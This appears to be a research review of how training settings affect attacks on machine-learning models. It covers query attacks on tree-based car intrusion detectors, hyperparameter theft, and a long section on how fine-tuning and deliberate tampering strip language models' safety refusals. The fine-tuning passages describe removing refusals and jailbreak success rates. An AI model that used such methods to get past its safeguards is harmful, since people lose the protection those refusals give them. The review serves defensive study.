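The attack was ZOO (zeroth-order optimisation), a query attack that estimates the gradient without access to the model's internals. It changes one feature of the input by a small amount $h$ and observes how much the loss changes:

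$$\hat{g}_j = \frac{\mathcal{L}(x + h e_j) - \mathcal{L}(x)}{h}$$

Here $e_j$ stands for a change in feature $j$ alone. ZOO repeats this for other features, moves the input in the direction that raises the loss, and starts again. Each estimate requires new predictions from the target, so a slower model takes longer to attack.

Barletta and colleagues used OTIDS, a public dataset of CAN messages. They trained each detector on 60% of the data and attacked a separate 20%, which contained 92,270 messages. For each number of trees, they ran the attack for about five minutes and estimated how long the whole set would take. At 1.2 seconds per message, five minutes is enough for about 250 messages, so the 31-hour figure is extrapolated from less than 0.3% of the messages.

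| Detector | Trees or rounds | Time for all examples | Time per example | Fitted line for $n$ trees or rounds, in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 81 | about 31 hours | 1.2 s | 8,876 + 1,244$n$ |
| Gradient boosting | 80 | about 2 hours | 0.08 s | 6,704 + 25$n$ |
| XGBoost | 80 | about 9 hours | 0.35 s | 31,375 + 33$n$ |

Barletta and colleagues found that attack time rose linearly with the number of trees for the forest and for gradient boosting, but they found no consistent linear trend for XGBoost. They conclude that the number of trees can act as an "intrinsic defense" in the first two models. According to the fitted lines, going from 10 to 100 trees makes an attack on the forest about six times as long, but the same increase in rounds makes an attack on gradient boosting only 32% longer. Barletta and colleagues describe both relationships as directly proportional, which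 would mean a tenfold increase in attack time.

The choice of model also affects attack time more than the number of trees does. The forest and the gradient-boosting model in the table have almost the same number of trees, but the attack on the forest takes about 15 times as long. Most of the gap is probably because scikit-learn's default forests grow much deeper trees than its default gradient-boosting models, and because the software evaluates the two differently.

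### The "window of opportunity"

Barletta and colleagues also timed how long detectors take to retrain on adversarial examples. It took about 150 seconds for a forest with 105 trees and 670 seconds for gradient boosting with 105 rounds. They argue that this shrinks the attacker's "window of opportunity", because an attacker who has entered the car's network needs hours to prepare, while the defender can retrain in minutes. They recommend the forest because it is slow to attack and quick to retrain.

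The retraining times don't include the 31 hours it takes to make the 92,270 adversarial examples in the retraining set of 461,350 messages. A defender who started at the same time as the attacker, with the same computer, would need those 31 hours plus the few minutes of retraining.

The defender could do all this before selling the car, but the attacker would then attack the retrained detector from the start. Barletta and colleagues leave the question of how long that attack would take to future work. They rate the benefit of their advice as "Very High" for detecting and responding to attacks and "High" for preventing them, but these ratings are qualitative judgements.

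### Seconds per example

A simple model of the total attack time is

$$T = N \times q \times t$$

where $N$ is the number of adversarial examples, $q$ the number of queries per example and $t$ the time per prediction. Adding trees raises $t$. If it also made the forest harder to fool, $q$ might rise too, but slower predictions alone would be enough to produce the straight line that Barletta and colleagues found. By that line, each extra tree adds about 0.013 seconds per example. Doubling the forest from 81 trees to 162 would raise the time per example from 1.2 to 2.3 seconds.

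The attacker may not need a large $N$. The 92,270 messages are a fifth of a research dataset, and there is no reason to think an intrusion requires that many different adversarial examples. Some intrusions involve many messages, but an attacker who finds one altered message that works may be able to send it repeatedly.

The time per prediction depends on the computer as well as the model. Barletta and colleagues used a six-core desktop processor, the AMD Ryzen 5 2600. The examples can be made independently, so an attacker with a copy of the detector and 31 such computers could finish in about an hour. The attacker could get a copy by buying the same model of car. If the manufacturer installs the same detector in every car, examples made with that copy may work on the others.

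An attacker without a copy would have to send the queries through the target car's own computer, which may be slower than a desktop, and could perhaps do so only while the car is running. If the car runs for an hour a day, 31 hours of queries would take a month.

A transfer attack avoids this delay because it doesn't query the target while making the examples. Barletta and colleagues describe one by Aloraini and co-authors, who trained surrogate models on data from a car's diagnostic port. The attack lowered one detector's F1 score, which reflects both missed attacks and false alarms, from 95% to 38%, and another's from 97% to 79%. More trees in the target would not have made these examples slower to produce.

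Extra trees also slow the detector's normal work. Suppose ZOO needs 100 predictions per example. At 1.2 seconds per example, each prediction takes 12 milliseconds, so a detector that checks messages one at a time can handle about 83 per second, while a busy CAN bus can carry more than a thousand. Processing messages in batches may help, but the larger forest still needs more computation. A programmed pause before each answer would also slow an attack, without making the detector more robust.

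Slowing an attack helps only if the defender can respond before it finishes. The full attack takes about 6 hours with 10 trees and 37 hours with 100, according to the fitted line, so the extra 90 trees matter only if the response takes between 6 and 37 hours. If the attacker needs just one example, the attack takes about 0.2 seconds with 10 trees and 1.4 seconds with 100, which is too fast for people to respond in either case. An automatic limit on suspicious queries might be fast enough, but it could count the queries directly, so it would not need a slower model.

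### Accuracy under attack

Barletta and colleagues did not measure how the number of trees affected the attack's success rate. They cite an earlier study by Barletta, Caivano and Catalano (2024), *Black-Box Adversarial ML Attacks on IDS and Multi-Domain Impact Analysis*, in which ZOO reduced the detectors' weighted accuracy by about 70%. Those detectors used default settings, which for a scikit-learn forest means 100 trees. A forest larger than the one with the 31-hour attack time was therefore still vulnerable.

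*Adversarial Manipulation of CAN Bus IDS*, a later paper by Barletta, Caivano and colleagues in Discover Artificial Intelligence, tested two attacks that need only the detector's final answer. The Boundary attack starts from an input that the model already gets wrong and moves it closer to the original while keeping the answer wrong. HopSkipJump searches for the boundary between two classes and estimates which way to move along it. Both reduced weighted accuracy by about 70%, but they took very different amounts of time, and the paper favours Boundary for this task. This is a good reason not to measure security by attack time, because an attacker can choose the faster attack and do about the same damage.

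ZOO is a particularly poor choice for measuring how long it takes to attack trees. A decision tree compares features with thresholds, so its output stays the same until a feature crosses one. If a tree tests whether a value is above 5, changing the value from 3 to 3.0001 has no effect, and ZOO estimates a gradient of zero. Barletta and colleagues set the step size $h$ to 0.2 instead of the default 0.0001, which makes crossing a threshold more likely.

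Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, measured how misleading ZOO can be. They attacked 200-tree XGBoost models that detect phishing addresses or network intrusions. Their robustness index is the average accuracy as the allowed change to each feature grows from zero to 0.3 standard deviations.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Robustness index, ZOO | Robustness index, Square Attack |
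|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing URLs | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.362 |
| UNSW-NB15 (network intrusions) | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.299 |

On the phishing data, the model looked almost perfectly robust to ZOO, but Square Attack, the random search that Zimmer and Karame also used, did severe damage. ZOO had 980 queries for each size of change, while Square Attack had only 150. In a separate test, giving ZOO ten times as many steps did not lower the model's robustness index. A defender who timed only ZOO could therefore conclude that the model was secure when the attack was slow and ineffective.

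These attacks can change features in ways that real network traffic would not allow. *Towards Adversarial Realism and Robust Learning for IoT Intrusion Detection and Classification* (Vitorino, Praça and Maia, 2023) used a more realistic attack on detectors for internet-connected devices. For example, the attack could not make the shortest gap between packets longer than the longest gap. The altered traffic also had to keep the characteristics of its type of attack, since a flood of requests slow enough to look normal might no longer overload a server.

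The attacker had at most 30 attempts per example. The forests had 100 trees, and the XGBoost and LightGBM models, both forms of gradient boosting, had 80 to 120. The attack reduced XGBoost's accuracy at recognising malicious traffic from over 99% to 68% on the IoT-23 dataset, and LightGBM's to 26% on Bot-IoT. After adversarial training with one altered copy of each malicious example, all three kinds of model stayed above 97% on Bot-IoT. This is far better evidence of protection than how long an attack takes, but the same tool produced the training examples and the attack, so a different attack might be more effective.

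The time a forest takes to answer makes no difference to an attacker who never queries it. *Hardening Random Forest Cyber Detectors Against Adversarial Attacks* (Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues, 2020) considers such an attacker, who controls infected computers in a company's network but cannot interact with its detector. The attacker slightly increases the duration of connections or the amount of data they carry, hoping to avoid detection.

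Apruzzese and colleagues defend a detector by using one forest to produce less rigid training labels for a second. If 69 of 100 trees in the first forest classify a connection as malicious, the second forest learns the label 0.69 instead of a yes or no. They report that this significantly improves robustness and that performance on unaltered traffic is comparable or better.

They also argue that attackers with complete control of a detector would probably do something more disruptive than craft adversarial examples. The same objection applies to the vehicle scenario, where the attacker tries to break into the detector's own module to obtain the correct labels. Someone with that access might be able to switch the detector off.

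A vehicle detector can fail by raising false alarms as well as by missing attacks, and attack time doesn't measure either failure. *Evaluating False Alarm and Missing Attacks in CAN IDS* (2026) examines both, using altered messages that still follow the CAN rules.

### Number of trees, depth and robust training

When a query attack fails, a stronger one might still succeed. *Verifying Robustness of Gradient Boosted Models* (Einziger, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) describes a tool, VeriGB, that translates a gradient-boosting model into a logical formula. A solver then either finds a permitted change to a given input that would alter the model's answer or proves that there is none. Unlike the result of a query attack, this proof does not depend on the attacker's skill, speed or number of attempts.

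Einziger and colleagues report that some configurations of gradient boosting tend to be inherently more robust than others. More trees could make a model less robust, because each tree adds thresholds, so a typical input may be close to more of them. A developer could check this by running the tool on models with different numbers of trees.

A single tree can be very easy to fool. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) tested single small trees on three datasets about credit and criminal justice. When the attacker could flip one yes-or-no feature per person, accuracy dropped by at least 60% for every tree but one. Choosing from a varied set of trees made it possible to find a more resistant one, but only if the trees differed in a way that mattered for the attack.

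Making the trees shallower does not help much. *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) reports that ordinary gradient-boosting models were much less robust than models trained for robustness at every depth and number of trees tested. The robust training method chooses each tree's splits to account for an attacker, and it also made random forests significantly more robust.

*Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) also found a large benefit from robust training. When trees of depth 8 were used to tell handwritten 1s from 5s, the error rate under attack was 1.2% with the paper's method and 10.5% with ordinary adversarial training. With robust training, trees of depth 4 had lower error under attack than trees of depth 2 on every dataset, but increasing the depth to 8 reduced the error further on only some of them, so developers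 need to choose the depth separately for each dataset.

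## How do fine-tuning settings affect the safety training of language models?

Fine-tuning a language model on harmless data can make it answer harmful requests that it used to refuse, and the fine-tuning settings affect how often this happens. In one experiment, better settings cut a Llama model's rate of harmful answers from 16% to under 5%. But good settings can't stop someone who has the model's weights from deliberately removing its refusals.

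### Safety training and further training

Developers first train a language model to predict text in a huge collection of documents, then train it on example conversations and on people's judgements of its answers. Safety training is the part of this second stage that teaches the model to refuse to answer questions such as how to rob a bank. Fine-tuning is a later round of training, usually on a much smaller dataset, that adapts the finished model to a particular job. The usual fine-tuning loss doesn't reward the model for continuing to refuse, so it keeps refusing only if the new training happens not to change that behaviour.

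Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that safety training often doesn't survive fine-tuning. They fine-tuned two chat models on Alpaca and Dolly, two popular collections of everyday instructions with answers. They gave each model 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 score the answers for harm from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of answers that scored 5, the most harmful rating.

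| Model | Dataset | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

The Llama runs lasted one epoch and used the officially recommended learning rate of 0.00002 and batch size of 128. The results don't include scores on ordinary tasks, so they don't show what benefit the fine-tuning brought.

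Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakens refusals in newer models. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports on 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Llama-3.1-8B originally complied with 0.7% of harmful requests. After fine-tuning on only 1,600 examples of general instructions or coding tasks, it complied with 34% to 59%. Fine-tuning on school maths problems and medical questions left refusals mostly intact in seven of the eight models.

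### What fine-tuning changes

The fine-tuned model might have forgotten which requests are harmful, or it might still recognize them but refuse them less often. To find out, Cao and colleagues trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to separate harmful from harmless requests using the original model's internal activity. They then applied the probe, without retraining it, to the fine-tuned versions.

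At the end of the request, the probe worked as well as before in all 138 models, including one that complied with 92% of harmful requests. At the last step before the answer, the gap between harmful and harmless requests had shrunk, typically to 38% of its original size in models that had become much more compliant and to 87% in the others. The information that a request is harmful therefore remains, but it leads to a refusal less often. Cao and colleagues don't claim that the shrinking gap causes the lost refusals, since it may only accompany them.

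*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion by measuring sharpness. After fine-tuning on just 100 harmless examples, sharpness in part of the final layer rose 11.2-fold for refusals but only 1.2-fold for science questions. The success rate of harmful requests rose from nearly zero to as much as 85.7%, while accuracy on the science questions fell by about 10%. Starting the model's answer with a stock refusal halved the success rate without retraining, which suggests the model had not forgotten what to refuse.

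The content of the training data also affects safety. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on questions from the Dolly and Alpaca datasets, once with the datasets' answers and once with answers the model had written itself. Training on its own answers reduced its safety far less, although the training procedure was the same. Fine-tuning seems to weaken refusals mainly when it teaches the model to answer in a new way.

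### Learning rate and batch size

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 on Alpaca with a higher learning rate and smaller batches than the official guide recommends. Both changes generally led to more harmful answers. Smaller batches make each step noisier and also increase the number of steps, so the batch-size comparison doesn't separate these two effects. One epoch of Alpaca takes about 3,100 steps with batches of 16 and about 390 with batches of 128.

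A high learning rate helped image classifiers trained from scratch resist query attacks. Fine-tuning a language model is different because the starting weights already reflect its safety training, and a high learning rate tends to move the model further from those weights.

Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* that poor settings, rather than an unavoidable trade-off, cause much of the damage to safety. They varied the learning rate, batch size, number of epochs and gradient accumulation. Gradient accumulation adds up the gradients from several batches before each step, so it works much like a larger batch. When the settings were gentler, they trained for more epochs to make up for slower learning.

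They measured harm as the share of 520 harmful requests that the model answered without using any of a list of refusal phrases. For ordinary ability they used MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks that another model scores from 1 to 10. These are the results for Llama-2-7B-Chat:

| Dataset | Method | Harmful answers | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | Default settings | 16.0% | 4.46 |
| Dolly | Tuned settings | 4.6% | 4.89 |
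| Dolly | Refusal examples added | 4.8% | 4.30 |
| Dolly | Weight averaging | 2.7% | 4.33 |
| Alpaca | Default settings | 18.5% | 4.98 |
| Alpaca | Tuned settings | 8.1% | 4.67 |
| Alpaca | Refusal examples added | 9.8% | 4.97 |
| Alpaca | Weight averaging | 3.1% | 5.38 |

Tuning the settings worked about as well as mixing refusal examples into the data, which requires collecting those examples. But the gains may be smaller in practice. Kim and colleagues say their default settings follow Qi and colleagues, but they used batches of 8 on each of two processors, while Qi and colleagues used 128. Part of the improvement may therefore come from correcting an unusually small batch size. With the recommended batch size, Qi and colleagues still found that 12% to 16% of answers were harmful, although they measured harmfulness differently.

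Tuning also changed ordinary performance slightly, raising the MT-Bench score on Dolly and lowering it on Alpaca. Another table in the paper lists the default Dolly model's score as 3.88 instead of 4.46, with the same rate of harmful answers. This gap between the two scores is larger than either change from tuning. MT-Bench also tests general conversation, which the model could do before fine-tuning, so a model that had learned almost nothing from Dolly might score well. A company that fine-tunes a model for legal work would therefore need to test it on legal work.

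Kim and colleagues repeated the Dolly comparison on two other small models. Tuned settings lowered the rate of harmful answers from 63% to 13% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 49% to 18% for Phi-3. However, scores on a set of complicated but harmless prompts fell by five to nine points across the three models. Against jailbreaks, which are harmful requests disguised to get past refusals, models trained with the tuned settings still failed 49% to 67% of the time. The tables don't include scores from before fine-tuning, so it is unclear how much of that weakness the models already had.

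The choice of data mattered at least as much as the settings. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 on 15,000 examples from ORCA, a third instruction dataset, and got no harmful answers and an MT-Bench score of 4.83. They could not fully explain why ORCA is so much safer than Dolly. An engineer who can choose between suitable datasets should probably test several before starting a long search over learning rates.

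### Epochs and luck

Studies disagree about whether longer fine-tuning does more damage to safety training. Qi and colleagues found that more epochs did not necessarily make models more harmful, perhaps because overfitted models are worse at answering anything. Fraser and colleagues found that over five epochs, harmfulness either kept rising or stayed at its new, higher level. In Kim and colleagues' runs, a high learning rate caused the damage early, and additional epochs made little difference after that.

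In Cao and colleagues' measurements, much of the safety loss also seems to occur early in fine-tuning. In runs that ended with clearly weaker refusals, compliance with harmful requests typically rose by 22 points over 200 steps, with 9 of those points in the first 25. Stopping after one epoch instead of five may therefore be too late to prevent most of the damage.

Chance explains some of the disagreement. Fraser and colleagues trained each model five times with different random seeds, which change details such as the order of the examples. After four epochs on Dolly, the small Llama model fulfilled 73% of harmful requests with one seed and 82% with another. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, the gap between the best and worst of three seeds was typically 5 points but reached 26. So a difference of a few points between single runs is weak evidence that a setting affects safety. The 11-point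 gain from tuning on Dolly is more convincing. Settings chosen when the model is used, such as how randomly it picks each word, also affect how often it refuses.

### Averaging the weights

If the damage comes from moving too far from the original weights, moving the fine-tuned weights part of the way back should help. Kim and colleagues tested this by mixing the original and fine-tuned weights. An equal mixture reduced harmful answers to about 3% or less, while ordinary performance stayed fairly steady.

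Their main method, which gives the lowest rates in the table above, keeps a running average during training:

$$\bar\theta_t = \eta\,\bar\theta_{t-1} + (1-\eta)\,\theta_t$$

Here $\theta_t$ are the weights after step $t$, $\bar\theta_t$ is the average, and $\eta$ is the share of the old average that carries over (in earlier formulas, $\eta$ was the learning rate). At $\eta = 0.25$, harmful answers on Dolly fell to 2.7%. At $\eta = 0.4$, harmful answers fell to zero, but the MT-Bench score dropped from 4.46 to 3.29.

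The formula does not explain results this good. With $\eta$ = 0.25, the average consists mostly of the last two or three steps. After ten steps, the original weights' share is $0.25^{10}$, about one part in a million, so the average should be almost the same as the latest weights. If training instead continues from the average after each step, this has the same effect as cutting the learning rate by a quarter. Neither version seems enough to remove five-sixths of the harmful answers. The code may differ from the printed formula, so anyone who wants to use the method should check it first. The direct mixture is easier to understand and needs no change to the training run.

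Averaging a model with another helps only if the other model is safer. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) reports that averaging chat models with the base models they came from, which had not yet learned to follow instructions, lowered the chat models' scores on a test of toxic language.

### Low-rank adapters

Many people fine-tune with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. For a weight matrix $W$, the fine-tuned version is

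$$W' = W + BA$$

where $B$ has only $r$ columns and $A$ only $r$ rows. The number $r$ is the rank. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has about 16.8 million weights, while a rank-16 adapter for it has 131,072, or 0.8% as many. A low rank limits the directions in which the matrix can change, but not how far it can move in them.

Adapters usually do less damage than full fine-tuning. In Kim and colleagues' Dolly experiment, an adapter gave 3.7% harmful answers instead of 16%, although the score on harmless prompts fell from 80% to 73%. Cao and colleagues compared the two methods on the same three instruction datasets:

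| Model | Original | With rank-16 adapters | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7% | 34–59% | 54–84% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1% | 23–34% | 41–71% |

The figures are the shares of harmful requests that the models complied with, and the ranges cover all datasets and seeds. Cao and colleagues don't report whether the adapters learned the new tasks equally well. Guo and colleagues found that adapters and a training method that favours flatter minima both give less protection as the amount of fine-tuning data grows.

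There is less evidence about the rank itself, and the results are mixed. In *SPQR* (2025), which tests image generators, harmless fine-tuning reduced safety more at higher ranks. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports the opposite for a different problem, in which narrow fine-tuning makes a language model misbehave on unrelated topics. In Qwen2.5-32B, this broad misbehaviour fell almost to zero as the rank rose from 1 to 64, while smaller models showed little of it at any rank. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025), which used an adapter to add safety, the rank had only a slight effect.

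None of the three experiments measured how often a chat model refuses requests after being fine-tuned on harmless data at different ranks, so for now engineers have little reason to choose a rank on safety grounds.

### Lower numerical precision

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits so that a model needs less memory. A model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits. The weights become less precise because they are rounded, since 4 bits can represent only 16 different values.

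Rounding changes a model's weights without any training, and such changes can affect refusals more than they affect ordinary ability. When Kim and colleagues added random noise to a model's weights, refusals had disappeared at a standard deviation of 0.004, while the MT-Bench score was declining only slowly.

A rough calculation shows how rounding compares. Suppose a block of weights runs from −0.06 to 0.06 and the stored values are evenly spaced. The standard deviation of the rounding error is the spacing divided by $\sqrt{12}$:

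| Bits | Stored values | Spacing | Typical rounding error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 256 | 0.0005 | 0.0001 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.008 | 0.0023 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.04 | 0.012 |

On these assumptions, the error from 8-bit rounding is far smaller than the noise that removed refusals, the error from 4-bit rounding is a little over half as large as that noise, and the error from 2-bit rounding is about three times as large. Real methods use better-chosen stored values, and rounding errors differ from random noise, so this comparison is only a rough guide to which bit widths may weaken refusals.

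According to the research summary in *Silent Alarm* (2026), compression usually weakens a model's safety, but moderate 4-bit compression sometimes preserves or even improves it. Fraser and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which 2-bit models were more vulnerable than 4-bit or 8-bit ones. Some compression methods also fine-tune the model, so they carry the risks of both fine-tuning and rounding. *Q-resafe* (2025) therefore tests methods with and without fine-tuning separately. A team that compresses a model should repeat its safety tests on the compressed version, because the model may refuse fewer harmful requests even if it still scores well on ordinary tasks.

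### Tuning fault or lasting weakness?

Kim and colleagues conclude that engineers can largely avoid safety problems by training more carefully. In *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) argue from theory that there are limits to how safe and capable a fine-tuned model can be at the same time. The two views are compatible if common settings fall short of those limits. On Dolly, tuning the settings improved both harm and MT-Bench scores, so the defaults were not on the Pareto frontier. On Alpaca, it reduced harm but also lowered the MT-Bench score, as one would expect closer to the frontier.

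For a well-meaning developer, much of the safety loss seems to be a fault that better settings and data can reduce. But the evidence for a nearly complete repair comes from small models, and Kim and colleagues' tuned versions still gave harmful answers to 5% to 18% of plain harmful requests. Nobody has shown that the same settings would preserve safety in the larger and newer models in Cao and colleagues' experiments, which used one fixed recipe for each type of fine-tuning.

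An attacker who downloads a model's weights can choose all of the training data and every setting, whereas a poisoner controls only part of the data. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models with downloadable weights against nine kinds of tampering, searching for the most damaging settings each time. They counted only results that kept the loss on a test of general knowledge and reasoning within 10%. Without this limit, the search could pick models too damaged to be of much use to an attacker, such as a version of Qwen3-8B that fell from 59% to 18% on the test.

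Each of the 21 models had at least one serious weakness. Their worst scores were all above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures how fully and convincingly a model answers harmful requests. Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.85 after malicious tampering and 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning. Even 0.35 is pessimistic for ordinary use, because Hossain and colleagues looked for the settings that did the most harm.

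The researchers also tuned the settings of two defences that developers can apply before releasing a model. One tuned defence cut Qwen3-8B's score from 0.56 to 0.07 against a deliberately weakened attack, but no version of either defence brought the score below 0.82 against the full attack.

Settings could still help when a company keeps the weights private and runs the fine-tuning for its customers, because the company then chooses most of the settings. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned a model on data designed to make it obey every instruction. With default settings, 46% of its answers were harmful, compared with none with tuned settings, and the MT-Bench score was the same. However, the data had only ten examples, so the gentle tuned settings may have left the model almost unchanged.

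In 2023, OpenAI let customers choose only the number of epochs when fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo, but this restriction did not stop Qi and colleagues from removing most of the model's refusals with a handful of harmful examples. In 2025, Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on Alpaca and Dolly through OpenAI's service, and the model became less harmful. By then the service included a safety evaluation, and perhaps other protections that OpenAI did not describe, so the improvement can't be credited to the training settings.

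## Does the protection hold against an attacker who knows the settings?

Some of the published gains should hold up, but the largest gains against transfer attacks are in doubt. Zimmer and Karame measured those gains with surrogate models trained on default settings, and an attacker who copied the defender's settings might do much better. The settings of the test attack can also make a model look more robust than it is. In one comparison, the same image classifier scored from 76% to 100%, depending on how the researchers configured the attack.

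### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should not depend on secrecy and should cause no trouble if the enemy obtained it. The modern form of Kerckhoffs's principle is that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, put it as "the enemy knows the system". The principle allows secrets, but they should be small and easy to replace. Generating a new key after a leak is much faster than building a new system.

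A learning rate would make a poor key because only a limited range of values trains a good model, and changing the value means training again. *(A)iSpy* (2026), which describes how compromised training software can leak a model's settings, uses a list of plausible values for five of them. The list allows 7,104 combinations, or less than 13 bits of information, while a common encryption key has 128 bits. An attacker may not need the right combination, because surrogate models trained with a range of plausible settings could be close enough.

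Many configurations are public. The software's documentation lists the defaults, and an engineer who adopts the settings Zimmer and Karame recommend is using numbers published in the paper's appendix.

### Solving for a hyperparameter

Attackers can sometimes calculate a setting from the finished model. Wang and Gong (2018), in *Stealing Hyperparameters in Machine Learning*, did this for λ, the strength of the penalty on large weights. Their attacker knows the training data, the algorithm and the weights. A customer of a cloud service can know all of this after uploading data, picking an algorithm and getting back a model, while the service keeps its choice of λ secret.

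Training looks for the weights $w$ that minimise the loss $L$ plus λ times the penalty $R$. At the minimum, the gradient of this sum is zero:

$$\nabla L(w) + \lambda \nabla R(w) = 0$$

The attacker can compute both gradients, so λ is the only unknown. A model with many weights gives one equation for each weight. Training rarely reaches the exact minimum, so the equations disagree slightly, and the attacker takes the value that fits them best. If $b$ is the gradient of the loss and $a$ the gradient of the penalty, that value is

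$$\hat\lambda = -\frac{a^\top b}{a^\top a}$$

Ridge regression, which fits a line and penalises the squared weights, makes a simple example. Take the two data points (1, 2) and (2, 3) and a line through the origin, $y = wx$. Training minimises

$$(2-w)^2 + (3-2w)^2 + \lambda w^2$$

Setting the gradient to zero gives $w = 8/(5+\lambda)$, so with λ = 1 the service returns $w$ = 4/3. The attacker, who has the data and the weight, computes half the gradient of the loss, $5w - 8 = -4/3$, and half the gradient of the penalty, $w = 4/3$. The equation is now $-4/3 + \lambda \cdot 4/3 = 0$, so λ = 1.

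Wang and Gong tested the attack on six real datasets, with values of λ from 0.001 to 1,000. For regression algorithms, the estimates were within 0.01% of the true value. The attack also worked on logistic regression, support vector machines and small three-layer neural networks. It was most accurate for ridge regression, where a formula gives the exact minimum. Wang and Gong proved that the error is zero at an exact minimum and, close to the minimum, grows in proportion to the distance from it.

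The attack can work even when the service hides the weights. On Amazon's machine-learning service, a full search for λ on a dataset of bank customers cost $1.02. Wang and Gong had the service run the search on 3% of the training data, then worked out the model's weights from its outputs for 200 queries. They used the weights to solve for λ and paid for one training run on all the data with that value. This cost $0.16, and the accuracy was within 1% of that of the model from the full search.

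The method recovers only λ, which corresponds to weight decay in the earlier sections. It doesn't recover the learning rate, batch size or number of trees, and it fails if the attacker doesn't know the algorithm. It should also be less accurate for large networks, because developers often stop training them well before the gradient reaches zero.

### Rounding the weights

As a defence, Wang and Gong suggest that the service round the weights before releasing them. In the example above, rounding 4/3 to 1.3 raises the attacker's estimate of λ to 8/1.3 − 5, or about 1.15, which is 15% too high. The model's predictions change by only 2.5%.

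In the experiments, rounding the weights to one decimal place changed the models' test performance by less than 2%. On one dataset, it made the attacker's error in estimating λ about a hundred billion times larger for ridge regression, where the error had been almost zero. For LASSO, which penalises the absolute size of the weights, the error grew only about a hundredfold, and the estimates stayed within about 0.1% of the true value. Rounding affects ridge regression more because the attacker divides by the weights, which are often small, so a small rounding error has a large effect. For LASSO, the attacker divides by the signs of the weights (+1 or −1), which rounding changes only when a weight becomes zero.

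Rounding λ does little against an attacker who wants it to train a surrogate, because a surrogate trained with λ = 1.15 would be much like one trained with λ = 1.

Later attacks recover other settings:

- The survey *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022) describes a model that predicts another model's batch size and optimiser.
- *A Plot is Worth a Thousand Words* (2023) shows how to infer the type of model, optimiser and batch size from plots in a scientific publication, without sending the model a single query. One suggested use is to train better surrogates.
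- *DeepTheft* (2023) works out the settings of a network's layers from a computer's power use, with scores close to 100%.
- In *(A)iSpy*, the compromised software hides the learning rate and other settings in the model itself, and the attacker reads them later from the weights or from the model's answers.

These attacks need different kinds of access, and few attackers will have every kind. But together the attacks cover most of the settings in this report, so a defender can't safely assume that any particular setting will stay secret.

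### Which gains depend on secrecy?

A query attacker queries the target model directly and gains little from knowing its learning rate. The measured gains against query attacks therefore don't depend on keeping the settings secret, though they may depend on the limit of 500 queries. Researchers usually test adversarial training against attackers who have the weights, and also knowing the settings gives these attackers almost no further advantage. In federated learning, Lachnit and Karame's adaptive attackers knew the honest clients' settings, and the recommended settings still reduced how long the backdoors lasted.

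In ordinary training, resistant settings make a backdoor harder to learn, and knowing the settings doesn't make it easier. An attacker could still use them to train a copy of the model and look for a trigger that needs less poison. *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* (2025) reports that a backdoor attack prepared on a surrogate model still worked when the target had a different architecture and optimiser, so keeping those choices secret would not have stopped it.

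Gains against transfer attacks are the most likely to depend on keeping the settings secret, because a transfer attacker chooses how to train the surrogates. In *On the Robustness of Distributed Machine Learning against Transfer Attacks*, Andreina, Zimmer and Karame (2024) describe the usual transfer attacker as knowing the architecture, dataset and hyperparameters but not the weights. In their later paper on tuning, Zimmer and Karame assume an attacker without access to the model's internal details or training data, and all ten surrogates use default settings. Their results apply only to this weaker attacker.

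In the same experiments, the model trained at a learning rate of 0.0001 withstood 48% of transfer attacks but only 13% of query attacks. The query attack therefore found a successful change within the permitted limit for about 87% of the images. Most images have adversarial examples nearby, which an attacker using the default surrogates often misses but might find with better surrogates.

### Would a matched surrogate do better?

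According to Zimmer and Karame, transfer fails because a smooth surrogate and a less smooth target have different weak spots. A surrogate trained at the target's low learning rate would also be less smooth, so its weak spots might be closer to the target's, which would weaken the protection. But low learning rates could also give each model different weak spots, even when the settings are identical, and the protection would then hold.

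Zimmer and Karame measured how similar two models' gradients were, but their surrogate was always trained at the default rate of 0.1. An easy first check would be to compare two models both trained at 0.0001 from different random starts. If their gradients were also nearly at right angles, the protection would probably not depend on keeping the settings secret.

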